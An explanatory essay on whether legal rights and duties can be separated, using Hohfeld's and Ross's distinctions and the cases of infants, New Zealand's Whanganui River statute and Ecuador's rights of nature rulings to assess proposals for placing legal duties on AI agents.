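# Rights without duties: what rivers, ecosystems and infants show about legal duties and rights for AI

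## Three claims about how rights and duties are connected

Most people who hold legal rights also owe legal duties. A woman who can sue her neighbour for breaking her fence must not break the neighbour's fence either. Some rights holders do not fit this pattern. A newborn baby has a right to care but is hardly capable of breaking a law, and several countries now have laws, usually called rights of nature laws, that give rights to a river, an ecosystem or nature as a whole. Philosophers have long used babies and animals to test theories of rights, and more recently people have used babies and rivers in an argument about AI.

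That argument is over whether the law should place duties directly on AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) say in *Law-Following AI* that it should. They use the term "law-following AI" both for agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, and for the proposal that the law require this design, especially for agents that do the work of government officials. Each agent would be a "legal actor", their term for an entity that has legal duties and whose actions the law treats as its own, whether or not it has rights.

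*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) gives reasons for placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, and not just rules on the companies that build them. At present no law applies to an AI system as such. Repeating a comparison from an earlier article, O'Keefe says that telling AIs to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows or rocks to follow it. Courts could use a legal fiction and treat an AI as having broken the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have. O'Keefe expects this fiction to work less well as agents do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and handing work to the copies. It also fails for any law written only for AIs, since no human could break one.

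The worry is that a legislature that gives AI agents duties may unintentionally give them rights as well, or make rights hard to refuse, because rights and duties usually occur together. O'Keefe accepts that adding rights becomes easier once the law recognises an entity and imposes duties on it. He considers this an advantage, because it is unclear whether AIs ought to have rights, but he denies that the law would be obliged to add them.

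O'Keefe and his co-authors list children and environmental features among the things the law protects while requiring less of them than of a competent adult. They take such cases to support severability, the thesis that the law can give an entity rights without duties, or duties without rights. Whether the cases support it depends on which connection between rights and duties is meant, and people confuse at least three.

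### Claim-rights

The American legal theorist Hohfeld (1913) complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. The first is a claim that someone else act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way. The second is a privilege, which is only the absence of a duty not to do something. The third is a power to change someone's legal position, and the fourth is an immunity against others changing one's own. Hohfeld kept "right" in its strict sense for the claim, which later writers often call a "claim-right" to avoid confusion.

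A debt shows how a claim-right works. Ann lends Ben $100, to be repaid on Friday. When Friday comes, Ann has a claim-right that Ben pay her, and Ben has a duty to Ann to pay. Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, describes the creditor's right and the debtor's duty as one relation seen from two vantage points. The formal definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, is that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Ben owes his duty to Ann in particular, so she is the one who can complain if he fails to pay, or release him from the debt.

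A privilege is a "right" of a sort, but unlike a claim-right, it gives no one else a matching duty. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but they don't agree to keep out of his way. The guest wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and the owners wrong nobody if they stop him by holding on to the dish. The question of whether rights bring duties with them is therefore best asked about claim-rights.

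### Correlativity, reciprocity and the converse

Correlativity is the thesis that whenever one party has a claim-right, another party has a matching duty. Reciprocity is the thesis that whoever holds rights must also bear duties. The converse claim is that whoever bears duties must also hold rights. In the debt example, correlativity means that Ben has a duty because Ann has a right. Reciprocity concerns only Ann, who must owe something to somebody because she holds a right. The converse claim concerns Ben, who must have some rights because he bears a duty.

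All three claims are true of two ordinary adults, which is probably why people seldom separate them. The case of an infant shows how they differ. If a six-month-old has a right to care, her parents have a duty to feed and shelter her. Her claim against abuse, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia also uses, puts a duty on everyone else. Correlativity therefore holds. But the baby has no duties that she could perform or fail to perform. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that very young children generally cannot face criminal charges or liability for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). If she has rights at all, reciprocity is false of her. The slogan "rights imply duties" covers both correlativity and reciprocity, so someone who accepts it because of the parents' duty may conclude that the baby must have a duty too.

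The British philosopher W. D. Ross drew nearly the same distinctions almost a century ago. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, split the saying that rights and duties are correlative into four logically independent statements about two parties, A and B:

1. If A has a right against B, then B owes A a duty.
2. If B owes A a duty, then A has a right against B.
3. If A has a right against B, then A owes B a duty.
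4. If A owes B a duty, then A has a right against B.

Statement 1 is correlativity, and Ross thought it was the only one of the four that was unquestionably true. Statement 3 is a strict form of reciprocity, in which anyone who has a right against a person must also owe that same person a duty. Statement 4 is the converse of statement 3.

Ross tested the list on animals because he found infants a more complicated case. Babies are not moral agents but will become them, so a defender of reciprocity can say that the parents' duty to support a child is balanced by the child's later duty to obey and look after the parents. This reply preserves reciprocity over a lifetime, but it gives up the idea that a right-holder must owe something now. It also doesn't explain how a child who dies at two, or a river, could have rights.

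He argues against statement 4 using the example of animals. People owe duties to animals. If people had rights against everyone they owe duties to, they would have rights against animals, and by statement 1 animals would then owe duties to people. But animals owe no duties because they are not moral agents. Since statement 1 is secure, statement 4 must be false.

Ross's argument only partly supports giving AI duties without rights. He showed that someone can owe a duty to another party without having a right against that party, but the humans in his argument still have many rights against each other. An AI agent with duties and no rights at all would be much odder. Animals and infants are not examples of such an agent, because in these cases they are owed the duties and others bear them.

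Ross was less sure whether animals have rights. If people owe duties to animals and animals owe none back, statements 2 and 3 cannot both be true. Either animals have rights without duties, and statement 3 (reciprocity) is false, or people owe them duties without their having corresponding rights, and statement 2 is false. He leaned towards the second answer, reasoning that an animal cannot make a claim. Theories that tie a right to its holder's capacity to choose can similarly hold that people owe duties to infants without infants having corresponding rights.

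Reciprocity still has defenders. The philosopher David Rodin argues that rights against harm and rights to assistance are best understood as arising from reciprocal relations between moral agents. His argument concerns the moral basis of a central class of rights, and a legislature can still protect those outside such relations. Correlativity is true by definition for claim-rights, as Feinberg notes, so no fact about infants could refute it. Reciprocity, by contrast, is a substantive view about who should or can have rights, and one good counterexample would refute it as a general rule.

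Correlativity alone also does not imply that an AI with duties has rights. Suppose the law forbids an AI agent to defraud the customers it deals with. If that duty has a matching claim-right, the customers hold it, and the agent gains no right. An argument that the agent should or will have rights needs either the converse claim or a prediction about what legislatures and courts will do once AI agents have duties, which depends more on politics than on logic.

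Some of the agent's duties might have no matching right. Feinberg accepts that claim-rights always entail duties but doubts that duties always entail rights. A motorist must stop at a red light, yet no particular person can claim the stop as his due the way a creditor can claim payment. Criminal law raises the same issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, the orthodox view is that criminal law gives the citizens it protects no legal rights of their own, though the civil law may give them parallel ones. O'Keefe and his co-authors care most about foundational laws, such as central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. On the orthodox view, then, many of the duties they want AI agents to obey would be owed to no individual.

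### Duties of conduct and liabilities

"Duty" also covers two things, and a bearer that is not an ordinary adult may have one without the other. Suppose that a driver carelessly hits a parked car. She had a duty of conduct to drive with care, which only she could keep or break by how she drove. Because she broke it, she now owes the car's owner money. That debt is a liability, which is legal responsibility for a debt or a harm that someone else can meet on her behalf. Her brother could pay it from her account while she was asleep. If nobody pays, a court in many legal systems may order her assets seized.

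Liabilities are easy to confuse with duties of conduct, because an adult's liability often follows from breaching such a duty. Suppose a two-year-old inherits a house and some money, along with a tax bill. Her guardian, the person or office that acts in law for someone who cannot act for herself, pays the bill from the inherited money. The law has treated the child as responsible for a debt, though she did nothing and understood nothing, and it would be strange to call her law-abiding because the bill was paid. As a rough test, an obligation is a liability if a guardian could discharge all of it with the entity's property while the entity itself did nothing.

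Hohfeld used "liability" in his own technical sense, for the position of a person whose legal relations someone else has the power to change. The sense that matters for rivers and infants is the ordinary one, as in a company's assets and liabilities.

The converse claim applies differently to the two kinds of burden. An entity that can pay a debt out of its own property must own property, and ownership has claim-rights at its core: other people must not interfere with what the owner owns. So an entity that pays its liabilities from its own property already holds some rights, and the converse claim is almost trivially true of it. (A fund belonging to someone else could pay instead, but then it is doubtful whose liability it is.) A duty of conduct doesn't presuppose property, but its bearer must be able to behave in more than one way and adjust its behaviour to a rule.

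O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI agents to have duties of conduct. They agree that nobody should blame the knife for a stabbing, but they think it would be perfectly reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder. A statute that gives a river liabilities, to be met by its guardians, is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in either direction. It matters which kind of burden a statute creates, and readers can't tell from the word "duties" alone.

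### What makes a legal person

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as a holder of rights or duties in its own name. It need not be human. Companies, universities and trade unions can be legal persons, and the Crown is one in England. Writers disagree over whether an entity needs both rights and duties to qualify, or only one of them.

In 1909 the American legal scholar John Chipman Gray gave the classic definition of a person as a subject of legal rights and duties. As Liebman shows, Gray did not require both, since he went on to say that anyone with rights but no duties, or duties but no rights, is still "a person in the eye of the Law". His contemporary John Salmond wrote "rights or duties" from the start. On this view, an infant or a river with rights and no duties is a person, and an AI agent with no rights would become one as soon as the law imposed a duty on it.

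O'Keefe and his co-authors avoid that result by using a narrower law-dictionary definition, under which legal persons have both rights and duties. This lets them say that a legal actor need not be a person. The dispute over whether duties would make AI agents persons is partly about words, since Gray would have called such an agent a person without supposing it had any rights. The choice of definition still has practical effects, because Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against recognising AI as a legal person. Under Gray's definition, imposing a duty on an AI agent would amount to recognising it as one.

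The legal theorist Visa Kurki rejects both definitions. On his account, which Liebman sets out, personhood is a cluster of separate features, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. The active features are the capacity to perform legal acts, such as making contracts or starting lawsuits, and the capacity to be held responsible in criminal or civil law. The passive features include protection of life and liberty and the capacity to own property and to suffer a legal wrong. Infants lack the active features but are still persons because they have enough of the passive ones. For example, they count as victims in criminal law and can sue for their injuries through a guardian. An AI agent that could be held responsible for its conduct but had none of the protections would have one active feature, which on Kurki's account is not enough to make it a person.

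## The Whanganui River and who carries its duties

In 2017 the Whanganui River, on New Zealand's North Island, became the first river in the world to be made a legal person by statute. The statute gives the river duties and liabilities in the same sentence as its rights, so people are wrong to cite it, as they often do, as a holder of rights that owes nothing in return. How much those duties matter depends on who has to perform them and who has to pay.

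### The settlement and the statute

The law settled an old dispute over who controlled the river. Whanganui Iwi, the Māori tribes (iwi) of the river, held it under their own customs in 1840, when fourteen of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a summary by Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for Treaty claims, describes what followed. By 1891 most of the tribes' eel weirs were gone, after the Crown altered the river for steamboats. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The tribes went to court over the riverbed in 1938 and finally lost in 1962. The Crown did not consult them before a hydroelectric scheme began diverting water from the headwaters in 1971.

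The Crown and Whanganui Iwi signed a settlement in 2014, and the New Zealand Parliament put it into law with the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The settlement included NZ$81 million in redress, but it did not make the tribes owners of the river. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, describe the river's personhood as a compromise between the two sides. The committee that examined the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* noted in its commentary that the new legal entity would be separate from both the Crown and the tribes.

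Section 12 of the Act recognises the river as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, with all its physical and metaphysical elements. The Act calls this whole Te Awa Tupua. Section 13 lists four values that represent its essence, several of them about the bond between the river and its people. Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person".

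Parliament has since used the river statute's formula, including its mention of duties, for a mountain. In 2025 it made Mount Taranaki and the peaks around it a legal person. According to FAOLEX's *Te Ture Whakatupua mō Te Kāhui Tupua 2025/Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act* (2025), an abstract in a United Nations database of laws, the mountain has full rights, powers, duties and liabilities, and a body with equal numbers of tribal and Crown appointees acts for it. Before either law, in 2014, Parliament made a forest, Te Urewera, a legal person and gave the Tūhoe people guardianship, as Land and Climate Review's *A longstanding battle* recounts.

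### The office that acts for the river

A river cannot sign a lease or pay a bill, so section 14 assigns that work to Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people whose purpose is to be the river's "human face". Te Pou Tupua acts in the river's name to exercise its rights and powers, perform its duties and take responsibility for its liabilities.

The tribes with interests in the river nominate one of the two people, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. The nominators jointly appoint both for three-year terms and must agree to remove either one. Both people must act in the river's interests. Their role is close to that of a guardian who manages a child's inheritance, though they have more to do. They speak for the river, act as landowner for its bed and run a $30 million fund for its health. The Crown also pays $200,000 a year for twenty years to support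 the office and its advisers.

Under section 21, Te Pou Tupua is responsible for the river's liabilities, apart from some that section 56 excludes. The two people who hold the office are not personally liable for what they do or fail to do as Te Pou Tupua, as long as they acted in good faith and the matter relates to their functions under the Act. Few people would take the job without such a rule, since one large claim could ruin them.

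The exclusions in section 56 mostly concern problems that began before the river owned any land. A schedule to the Act gives the details:

| Where the liability comes from | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Contamination from the time when the Crown held the land | The Crown |
| Structures and authorised activities that were there before the river received the land | The Crown, for any liability it already had |
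| Public access and navigation | Not the river, and the schedule names nobody else |
| Local property taxes on the riverbed | Nobody, because the land is exempt |
| Te Pou Tupua's own decisions as landowner | Te Pou Tupua, on the river's behalf |

### Following a bill to whoever pays

For tax purposes, the river and Te Pou Tupua count as the same person. If Te Pou Tupua leases part of the riverbed to a canoe company for $10,000 a year, section 25 treats the rent as Te Pou Tupua's income, not the river's. A tax notice addressed to the river counts as a notice to Te Pou Tupua. Te Pou Tupua's income is usually exempt from income tax, but if it spends $10,000 on something outside the purposes of the river framework, the law treats it as having received $10,000 of taxable income.

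Te Pou Tupua would then have to pay the tax, and the river itself would not have to do anything at any stage. If Te Pou Tupua failed to pay, it and the river would be jointly and severally liable, so the tax authority could demand the whole amount from either. Te Pou Tupua's two members might be less protected than usual, because their immunity covers only acts that relate to their functions under the Act, and this bill came from spending on something else.

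A claim against the river as a landowner works differently. Suppose Te Pou Tupua hires a contractor to pull fallen trees out of the riverbed, and the work makes a farmer's bank collapse, costing her $500,000. She sues Te Awa Tupua as owner of the bed and wins. Te Pou Tupua must take responsibility for the debt, but it cannot sell or mortgage the riverbed to raise the money, because section 43 forbids both. It also cannot simply hand over the $30 million fund, because it must give out the Crown's contribution as competitive grants. It may spend the fund's income on the costs of performing its functions, which might include damages.

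If that money is not enough, Te Pou Tupua must notify the trustees who act for Whanganui Iwi, the Minister of Finance and the Minister for Land Information. The trustees and ministers may agree to help, but the Act does not oblige them to. The farmer could therefore win her case and still go unpaid, because most of what the river owns cannot be taken to pay her. An ordinary company in the same position would have to sell its land.

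### What the river owns and what it can refuse

The river's rights are also narrower than the phrase "all the rights of a legal person" suggests. Under section 41, the river received only the parts of its bed that the Crown owned, along with the Crown's gravel, sand and shingle there. The transfer excluded roads, railways and structures, and private owners kept their parts of the bed. Land that had been in a national park or conservation area immediately regained that status, with the same officials in charge. Collins and Esterling find it curious that the law treats the river as an indivisible whole but gives it title to only parts of its bed.

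The river does not own its water either. Collins and Esterling explain that nobody can own water under the common law, so Parliament did not take away something that other landowners have. But section 46 goes further and provides that people do not need Te Pou Tupua's consent to take, dam or divert the water, or to discharge things into it. They may still need permission from the regional council, which can decide to treat Te Pou Tupua as an "affected person" when considering the application. The river has more say over its bed, since a company that wants to drive piles into it may have to ask Te Pou Tupua.

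Section 16 protects existing private property rights, and section 46 preserves existing permits, including those for taking water. The hydroelectric scheme was a main grievance behind the settlement, but the new status gave the river no power to stop the diversions. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *New Zealand court case* describes an earlier Māori challenge to the scheme's water permits. The challenge led to an Environment Court ruling in 2004 and failed in 2006. Genesis Energy, the power company that holds the permits, now appoints one member of the group of up to 17 that writes the river's strategy.

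The river has some legal protection. It owns part of its bed, so it has an owner's claim-rights against other people, and Te Pou Tupua can go to court in its name. Officials making decisions under one list of other statutes must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values, while under a second list they need only have "particular regard" to them. Neither requirement amounts to a veto, and officials keep the discretion they had before, although section 15 allows them to treat the river's status as the deciding factor.

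One provision protects the river even against its own representatives. Under New Zealand's main planning statute, an authority normally ignores a project's effects on an affected person who has agreed to the project in writing. Section 63 makes an exception for the Whanganui, so the authority must still consider harm to the river even if Te Pou Tupua consents to the project.

### How people have used the status since 2017

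Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink complain that most academic writing on the Act concentrates on the novelty of making a river a person. They look instead at how personhood worked in two projects on the river. Ireland (2021), in *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa*, likewise examines how far the Act had influenced decisions about activities that affect the river.

According to Water Education Foundation's *The Te Awa Tupua Act*, the Act deliberately moves away from litigation and puts community decisions at its centre. The best-known example of the Act at work is Te Pūwaha, the rebuilding of the port at Whanganui. When the Act won an international award in 2025, the World Future Council cited the port as a step towards carrying out the Act, as Te Ao Māori News' *Groundbreaking New Zealand law wins global award* (2025) reported. The council also thought people should see the Whanganui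 model as Indigenous law and not only as a rights of nature law.

New Zealand's Parliament has had to take account of the river in later legislation. The *Fast-track Approvals Act 2024*, which speeds up permission for large projects, defines "identified Māori land" to include land that is part of a natural feature with legal personhood. It also added an entry to the list of statutes under which officials must recognise and provide for the river's status.

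The river's ownership of its bed also affects its neighbours. During the passage of the original bill, another tribe, Ngāti Maniapoto, worried that riverbed given to Te Awa Tupua would no longer be available for its own settlement. The New Zealand Parliament's *Ngāti Hāua Claims Settlement Act 2026* (2026) and *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* both have provisions on how the river's statute affects certain land. The bill's provisions cover transfers of land that may include parts of the riverbed. It passed its final reading on 3 September 2026, according to the New Zealand Government's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* (2026). In these cases the river appears as a landowner whose boundaries other people have to respect, a fairly ordinary role for a legal person.

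Critics think that legal personhood has changed too little for the river. Reynecke calls the Act an "instrumentally hollow framework" and argues that the symbol of personhood has distracted people from the river's lack of decision-making power. In Reynecke's view, the Crown still has the control that matters, but Reynecke does value how the Act adapts a Western legal form to a Māori view of the world. The river did not pay damages in any of the uses described here, so the statute is the main evidence of how its liabilities would work in a contested case.

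### River and people in the Māori account

The river has duties under New Zealand's ordinary law, but the Act also records a Māori account of obligations between the river and its people. The third value in section 13 is a saying of the Whanganui tribes, "I am the River and the River is me". Under the Act, this means that the tribes have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility for its health and well-being. The first value concerns how the river supports and sustains the communities along it.

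Collins and Esterling connect these values to two Māori ideas. The first is kinship, which extends to the environment and the dead. The tribes regard the river as an ancestor, and people do not own their relatives. The second is kaitiakitanga, an obligation to care for the natural world, which follows from that kinship. In the tribes' view, people always had this obligation, so it does not depend on the rights the river received in 2017.

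In this account, the river's side has responsibilities too. A statement at the end of the Act describes the river's rapids, of which people have identified more than 240. According to the tribes, a spiritual guardian lives in each rapid and is responsible for the health of the river and its people. The local clan is in turn responsible for maintaining the rapid's life force. Neither obligation depends on a contract or on an ability to obey rules.

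The phrase "rights without duties" is therefore misleading here, even apart from section 14. It implies that people gave the river a benefit and asked for nothing back, whereas in the tribes' view the river has sustained them all along. That view does not give the river a legal duty to sustain anyone. Section 13 describes the river's support for its people but does not require it, so the tribes could not sue the river for failing to feed them if the eels disappeared. The Māori account resembles reciprocity, but it rests on kinship between the parties, not on a general condition that every right-holder must meet.

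The second and fourth values describe Te Awa Tupua as a single entity, and the fourth includes "many elements and communities" in it. If the people of the river are part of the legal person, then some of what they do for the river is the river caring for itself, and it is no longer obvious that the river cannot act. But the rest of the Act treats the tribes, the councils and Te Awa Tupua as separate parties with separate property.

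Simon (2026) argues in *The limits of legal personhood* that the Act distorts the Māori ideas it borrows. The river becomes a legal subject only through human representatives, whom the state helps to choose, and the state keeps the final authority. Simon would prefer institutions that start from Māori authority over land and water, with an ethic of reciprocity tied to place. If Simon is right, the river's legal duties are part of the Western form that Parliament gave to an older relationship, so they are poor evidence of what the tribes believe the river owes.

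### The Ganges, the Yamuna and the cost of floods

India soon faced the question of who pays for a river. In March 2017, within days of the New Zealand Act, the High Court of Uttarakhand state declared the Ganges and the Yamuna living entities with the status of a legal person. The court cited the New Zealand law as precedent (Kelly, 2020) and, like that law, gave the rivers duties and liabilities as well as rights. It named officials, including the state's most senior civil servant, to act for the two rivers as parents act for a child. A second ruling that month extended legal personality to glaciers, lakes, forests and wetlands.

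The state government appealed to India's Supreme Court. Both rivers flow through several other states, so it was unclear how officials from Uttarakhand could be responsible for the whole of each river. The government also worried that if the Ganges flooded and drowned people or destroyed their homes, the families might sue the river, and the official who acted for it or the state might have to pay. The Supreme Court stayed the first ruling in July 2017 without answering the question about floods. A stay only suspends a ruling while an appeal is pending, although Kelly describes the ruling as overruled and Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2026) describe it as overturned.

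New Zealand's statute deals with part of the problem. It gives immunity to the two people who act for the river, and its schedule separates old liabilities from new ones, whereas the Indian court only declared the rivers to be persons and appointed guardians. However, the New Zealand list of excluded liabilities does not include flood damage. A farmer whose fields flooded would have to rely on the general law and would probably need to show that somebody had been careless. Te Pou Tupua might be careless about the land it manages, for example by leaving a dangerous pile of logs in the riverbed, but the water cannot be careless, and the river, as a legal person, does not own the water.

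The American law professor Christopher Stone had considered the same problem in 1972, in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the article that made legal rights for natural objects a serious topic among lawyers. Stone wanted a guardian to be able to sue for damage to a river or a forest, with the money going into a trust fund for its benefit. He noted that the fund might also pay people whom the river or forest had harmed, since rivers drown people and ruin crops, and forest fires spread to nearby towns.

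Stone saw that when the Nile floods, it is hard to say whether the river, the mountains or the snow that melted on them is responsible. His fund can compensate flood victims without anyone deciding that the river did wrong, much as an insurance scheme can. The Whanganui also has a fund, with $30 million from the Crown, but the Act directs it towards the health of the river, and a flood victim has no clear claim on it.

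### Which duties a river can have

A river can have liabilities. Te Pou Tupua could pay both the tax bill and the farmer's damages from the river's property without the river doing anything. Whether the property is sufficient is a practical matter, and a legislature could protect the river's creditors better by setting up a larger fund or making the state guarantee the debts.

Some of the river's duties need more than money. When someone finds a Māori artefact in the Whanganui, section 68 normally places it in the custody of Te Awa Tupua until the authorities settle who owns it. The river has legal custody, but Te Pou Tupua has to store the artefact and tell the Ministry for Culture and Heritage about it. If the artefact goes missing through neglect, the people who were looking after it are at fault.

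The law can count Te Pou Tupua's failure as the river's failure, just as it counts a director's fraud as the company's. But a rule addressed to a company can change nearly everything about how it behaves, because a company consists largely of what its people do, whereas Te Pou Tupua does not control the river's current. If Parliament forbade the Whanganui to flood farmland, the river could not obey, and the rule would have an effect only if engineers and councils treated it as an instruction to build better banks.

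The river's movements have legal consequences. If the Whanganui naturally shifts its course onto certain kinds of Crown land, section 53 transfers that land to Te Awa Tupua, and if the river later leaves it, the land can go back to the Crown. But the law doesn't require the river to take any particular course. It treats the movement as it would an earthquake, by settling who owns what afterwards.

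A river therefore cannot have a duty of conduct, the kind of duty that O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI agents to have. They would not be satisfied if an agent obeyed an illegal order and a guardian then paid compensation. Under its statute, the Whanganui is a legal person with rights, liabilities and some duties that other people perform for it. Supporters of severability can still cite it as an example of rights without duties of conduct, but not of rights without any duties.

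## Ecuador's constitutional rights of nature

In 2008, Ecuador gave rights to nature without attaching any duties or liabilities, nine years before New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. Nearly 64 percent of voters approved Ecuador's new constitution in a referendum that year, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The Australian Earth Laws Alliance describes it as the first national constitution to recognise legal rights of nature. The rights belong to nature as a whole, also called Pacha Mama, or Mother Earth, in the constitution.

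### What the constitution provides

In the Constitute Project's English translation of the *Constitution of the Republic of Ecuador* (2008), Article 10 names people and communities as bearers of rights and makes nature "the subject of those rights that the Constitution recognizes for it".

Article 71 gives nature a right to have its existence respected, along with its structure, functions, evolution, and ability to maintain and renew its life cycles. Article 72 adds a right to restoration, which is separate from any compensation for people who depend on the damaged place. If an oil company poisons a lake, for example, it may have to pay the fishermen for their lost catch and still have to clean the lake.

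Article 73 requires the State to restrict activities that might wipe out a species, destroy an ecosystem or permanently change natural cycles, but it does not mention a right. Article 74 gives people a right to benefit from the environment and its natural wealth, so the constitution does not require them to leave nature alone.

Article 83 lists seventeen duties of Ecuadorians, and article 9 gives foreigners in the country the same duties as citizens. The sixth duty listed is to respect the rights of nature, preserve a healthy environment and use natural resources sustainably. The constitution requires nothing from nature in return. By contrast, the sixteenth duty requires parents to feed and raise their children, and children to help their parents when the parents need it. Ross thought a defender of reciprocity could point to this kind of lifetime exchange.

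### How this differs from legal personality

Unlike the Whanganui, nature in Ecuador has no office that acts for it and no land or fund of its own. Article 1 makes oil, minerals and other non-renewable resources the property of the State, and article 12 makes water a national asset for public use. It is hard to see how nature could have a liability without a guardian to pay it or property to pay it from. Nature also cannot have duties of conduct, for the same reason a river cannot. It is therefore a clearer example than the Whanganui of a right-holder that owes nothing.

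No single guardian acts for nature, so article 71 lets any person, community, people or nation call on public authorities to enforce nature's rights. Under article 86, a claimant can file the case orally, without a lawyer and without citing the rule that the defendant broke. When the defendant is a public institution, the judge presumes that the claim is true if the institution does not disprove it or does not provide information.

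Lawyers call this open standing, "standing" being the entitlement to bring a case. It avoids relying on a guardian, who might be timid or too close to the government. But claimants can have motives of their own, and two of them can disagree about what a forest needs. Nobody has the authority to release a mining company from its duty to nature, the way Ann could release Ben from his debt.

### The Los Cedros forest

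Los Cedros is a cloud forest in north-western Ecuador, on slopes between 980 and 2,200 metres above sea level. The government declared it a protected forest in 1994. According to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021), the Ministry of Mining granted two concessions, each of almost 5,000 hectares, to the state mining company, ENAMI, in March 2017. That December the Ministry of Environment allowed the first phase of exploration by issuing an environmental registration, a permit for projects that it considers low-impact.

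In November 2018 the municipality of Cotacachi, where the forest lies, sued the environment minister and the head of ENAMI on nature's behalf. A local judge rejected the claim eight days later as a purely administrative matter. On appeal, a provincial court cancelled the permit because the authorities had not consulted nearby communities, but it did not examine the rights of nature. The Constitutional Court then selected the case to set a binding precedent, and decided it in November 2021 by seven votes to two.

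The defendants argued that they could not have violated nature's rights, because exploration was at an early stage and had done no damage. In response, the Court applied the precautionary principle, which it found in article 73. Under this principle, if an activity risks serious and irreversible harm and scientists are uncertain about that harm, the State must take effective protective measures in time. Los Cedros has many endangered species and some that live nowhere else, and their extinction would be irreversible. The Court held that the environment ministry had violated the forest's rights.

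One of the seven, Judge Enrique Herrería Bonnet, agreed with the result but thought uncertainty was too loose a test, since scientists can rarely be sure of all of a project's effects. He would have asked whether there were plausible signs that mining could cause extinctions, destroy the ecosystem or permanently alter natural cycles. He thought Los Cedros met this stricter test.

The Court banned mining and all other extraction in the forest, and confirmed the cancellation of the permit and the related water permits. ENAMI and its partners had to stay out, remove anything they had built and replant damaged areas at their own expense. The companies left the forest after the judgment. The ministry had six months to start work on a management plan with local residents, and a year to revise its rules on permits. The Court also told the Ombudsman, a public office that defends people's rights,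 to inspect the forest every three months for a year. These orders placed duties only on companies and public bodies, not on the forest.

### The Vilcabamba River

Such an order is often harder to enforce than to win. In the southern province of Loja, the provincial government widened a road beside the Vilcabamba River without an environmental licence, and its builders tipped rock and soil into the water. Floods then damaged land downstream. Two of the landowners sued on the river's behalf, and in March 2011 the provincial court ruled in the river's favour and ordered the government to repair the damage. The Australian Earth Laws Alliance lists the case as a success, but the government was slow to comply, and the landowners had to go back to court to ask for enforcement.

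The river had flooded the landowners' fields, but the case concerned the province's duties to the river, not any duty the river had to the landowners. In the Ganges case, by contrast, officials had feared that flood victims might sue the river.

The constitution has strong remedies for delay on paper. In the Constitute Project's text of article 86, a case ends only when the authorities have fully carried out the judgment, and the judge must order the dismissal of public servants who fail to comply. But these remedies depend on somebody noticing the failure and complaining. On the Whanganui, Te Pou Tupua has public money to look after the river's interests. In Ecuador anyone may do this work, but no private person has to. The Vilcabamba's neighbours had a reason to do it because they happened to have land at stake. The Los Cedros judgment partly deals with this reliance on volunteers by giving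 a public office the job of carrying out inspections.

### Estrellita the monkey

In January 2022 the Constitutional Court applied the rights of nature to a single animal, a woolly monkey named Estrellita. Seven judges supported the ruling. Inside Climate News' *Ecuador's High Court Rules That Wild Animals Have Legal Rights* reported that it was probably the first such ruling by any court.

Ana Burbano, a librarian in Ambato, had kept the monkey Estrellita at home for 18 years, since Estrellita was a month old. In September 2019 officials seized Estrellita because Burbano had no licence for a wild animal, and took her to a zoo. Estrellita died within a month. In December Burbano applied for habeas corpus, the remedy against unlawful detention, asking for Estrellita's return and a licence to keep her. Burbano's lawyers later said they had not known of the death. Two lower courts refused the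 application.

In *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022), the Constitutional Court of Ecuador held that the rights of nature protect individual wild animals as well as species and ecosystems. The court treated animal rights as a special part of the rights of nature. According to Verfassungsblog's *Monkeys in Their Own Right* (2022), the judgment helped clarify how the two are related. The content of an animal's rights depends on its species. For example, condors and river dolphins both have a right to food, but condors eat carrion and river dolphins eat mostly fish.

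The judges also said that a wild animal has a right to behave as its species naturally does, so the State must protect that behaviour, and neither the State nor any person may interfere with it. They criticised the officials for seizing Estrellita without considering her condition or whether she needed a period of transition. They thought that her removal from the wild and her years in a house had also harmed her rights, but they could not declare a violation on that point because of the limits of a habeas corpus case. The claimant was thus one of the people whose conduct they criticised, which can easily happen under open standing. *Constitutional Court of Ecuador Recognizes Animal Rights in Landmark Ruling* (2022), from the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program, which had filed a brief in the case, reports that the ruling also requires new legislation on animal rights.

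### Who has the matching duties

| Right-holder | Who brought the claim | Who had the matching duties |
|---|---|---|
| Los Cedros forest | The municipality of Cotacachi | The environment ministry, and ENAMI and its partners |
| Vilcabamba River | Two landowners | The provincial government of Loja |
| Estrellita | Ana Burbano | The environment ministry, and anyone who takes or keeps a wild animal |

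In all three cases, someone had a duty that matched the right, as correlativity requires. But the forest, the river and the monkey held their rights without owing duties to anyone, so reciprocity fails. The Constitutional Court rejected reciprocity almost explicitly in Estrellita's case, when it wrote that the constitution does not protect only those who have the legal capacity to exercise rights and take on obligations.

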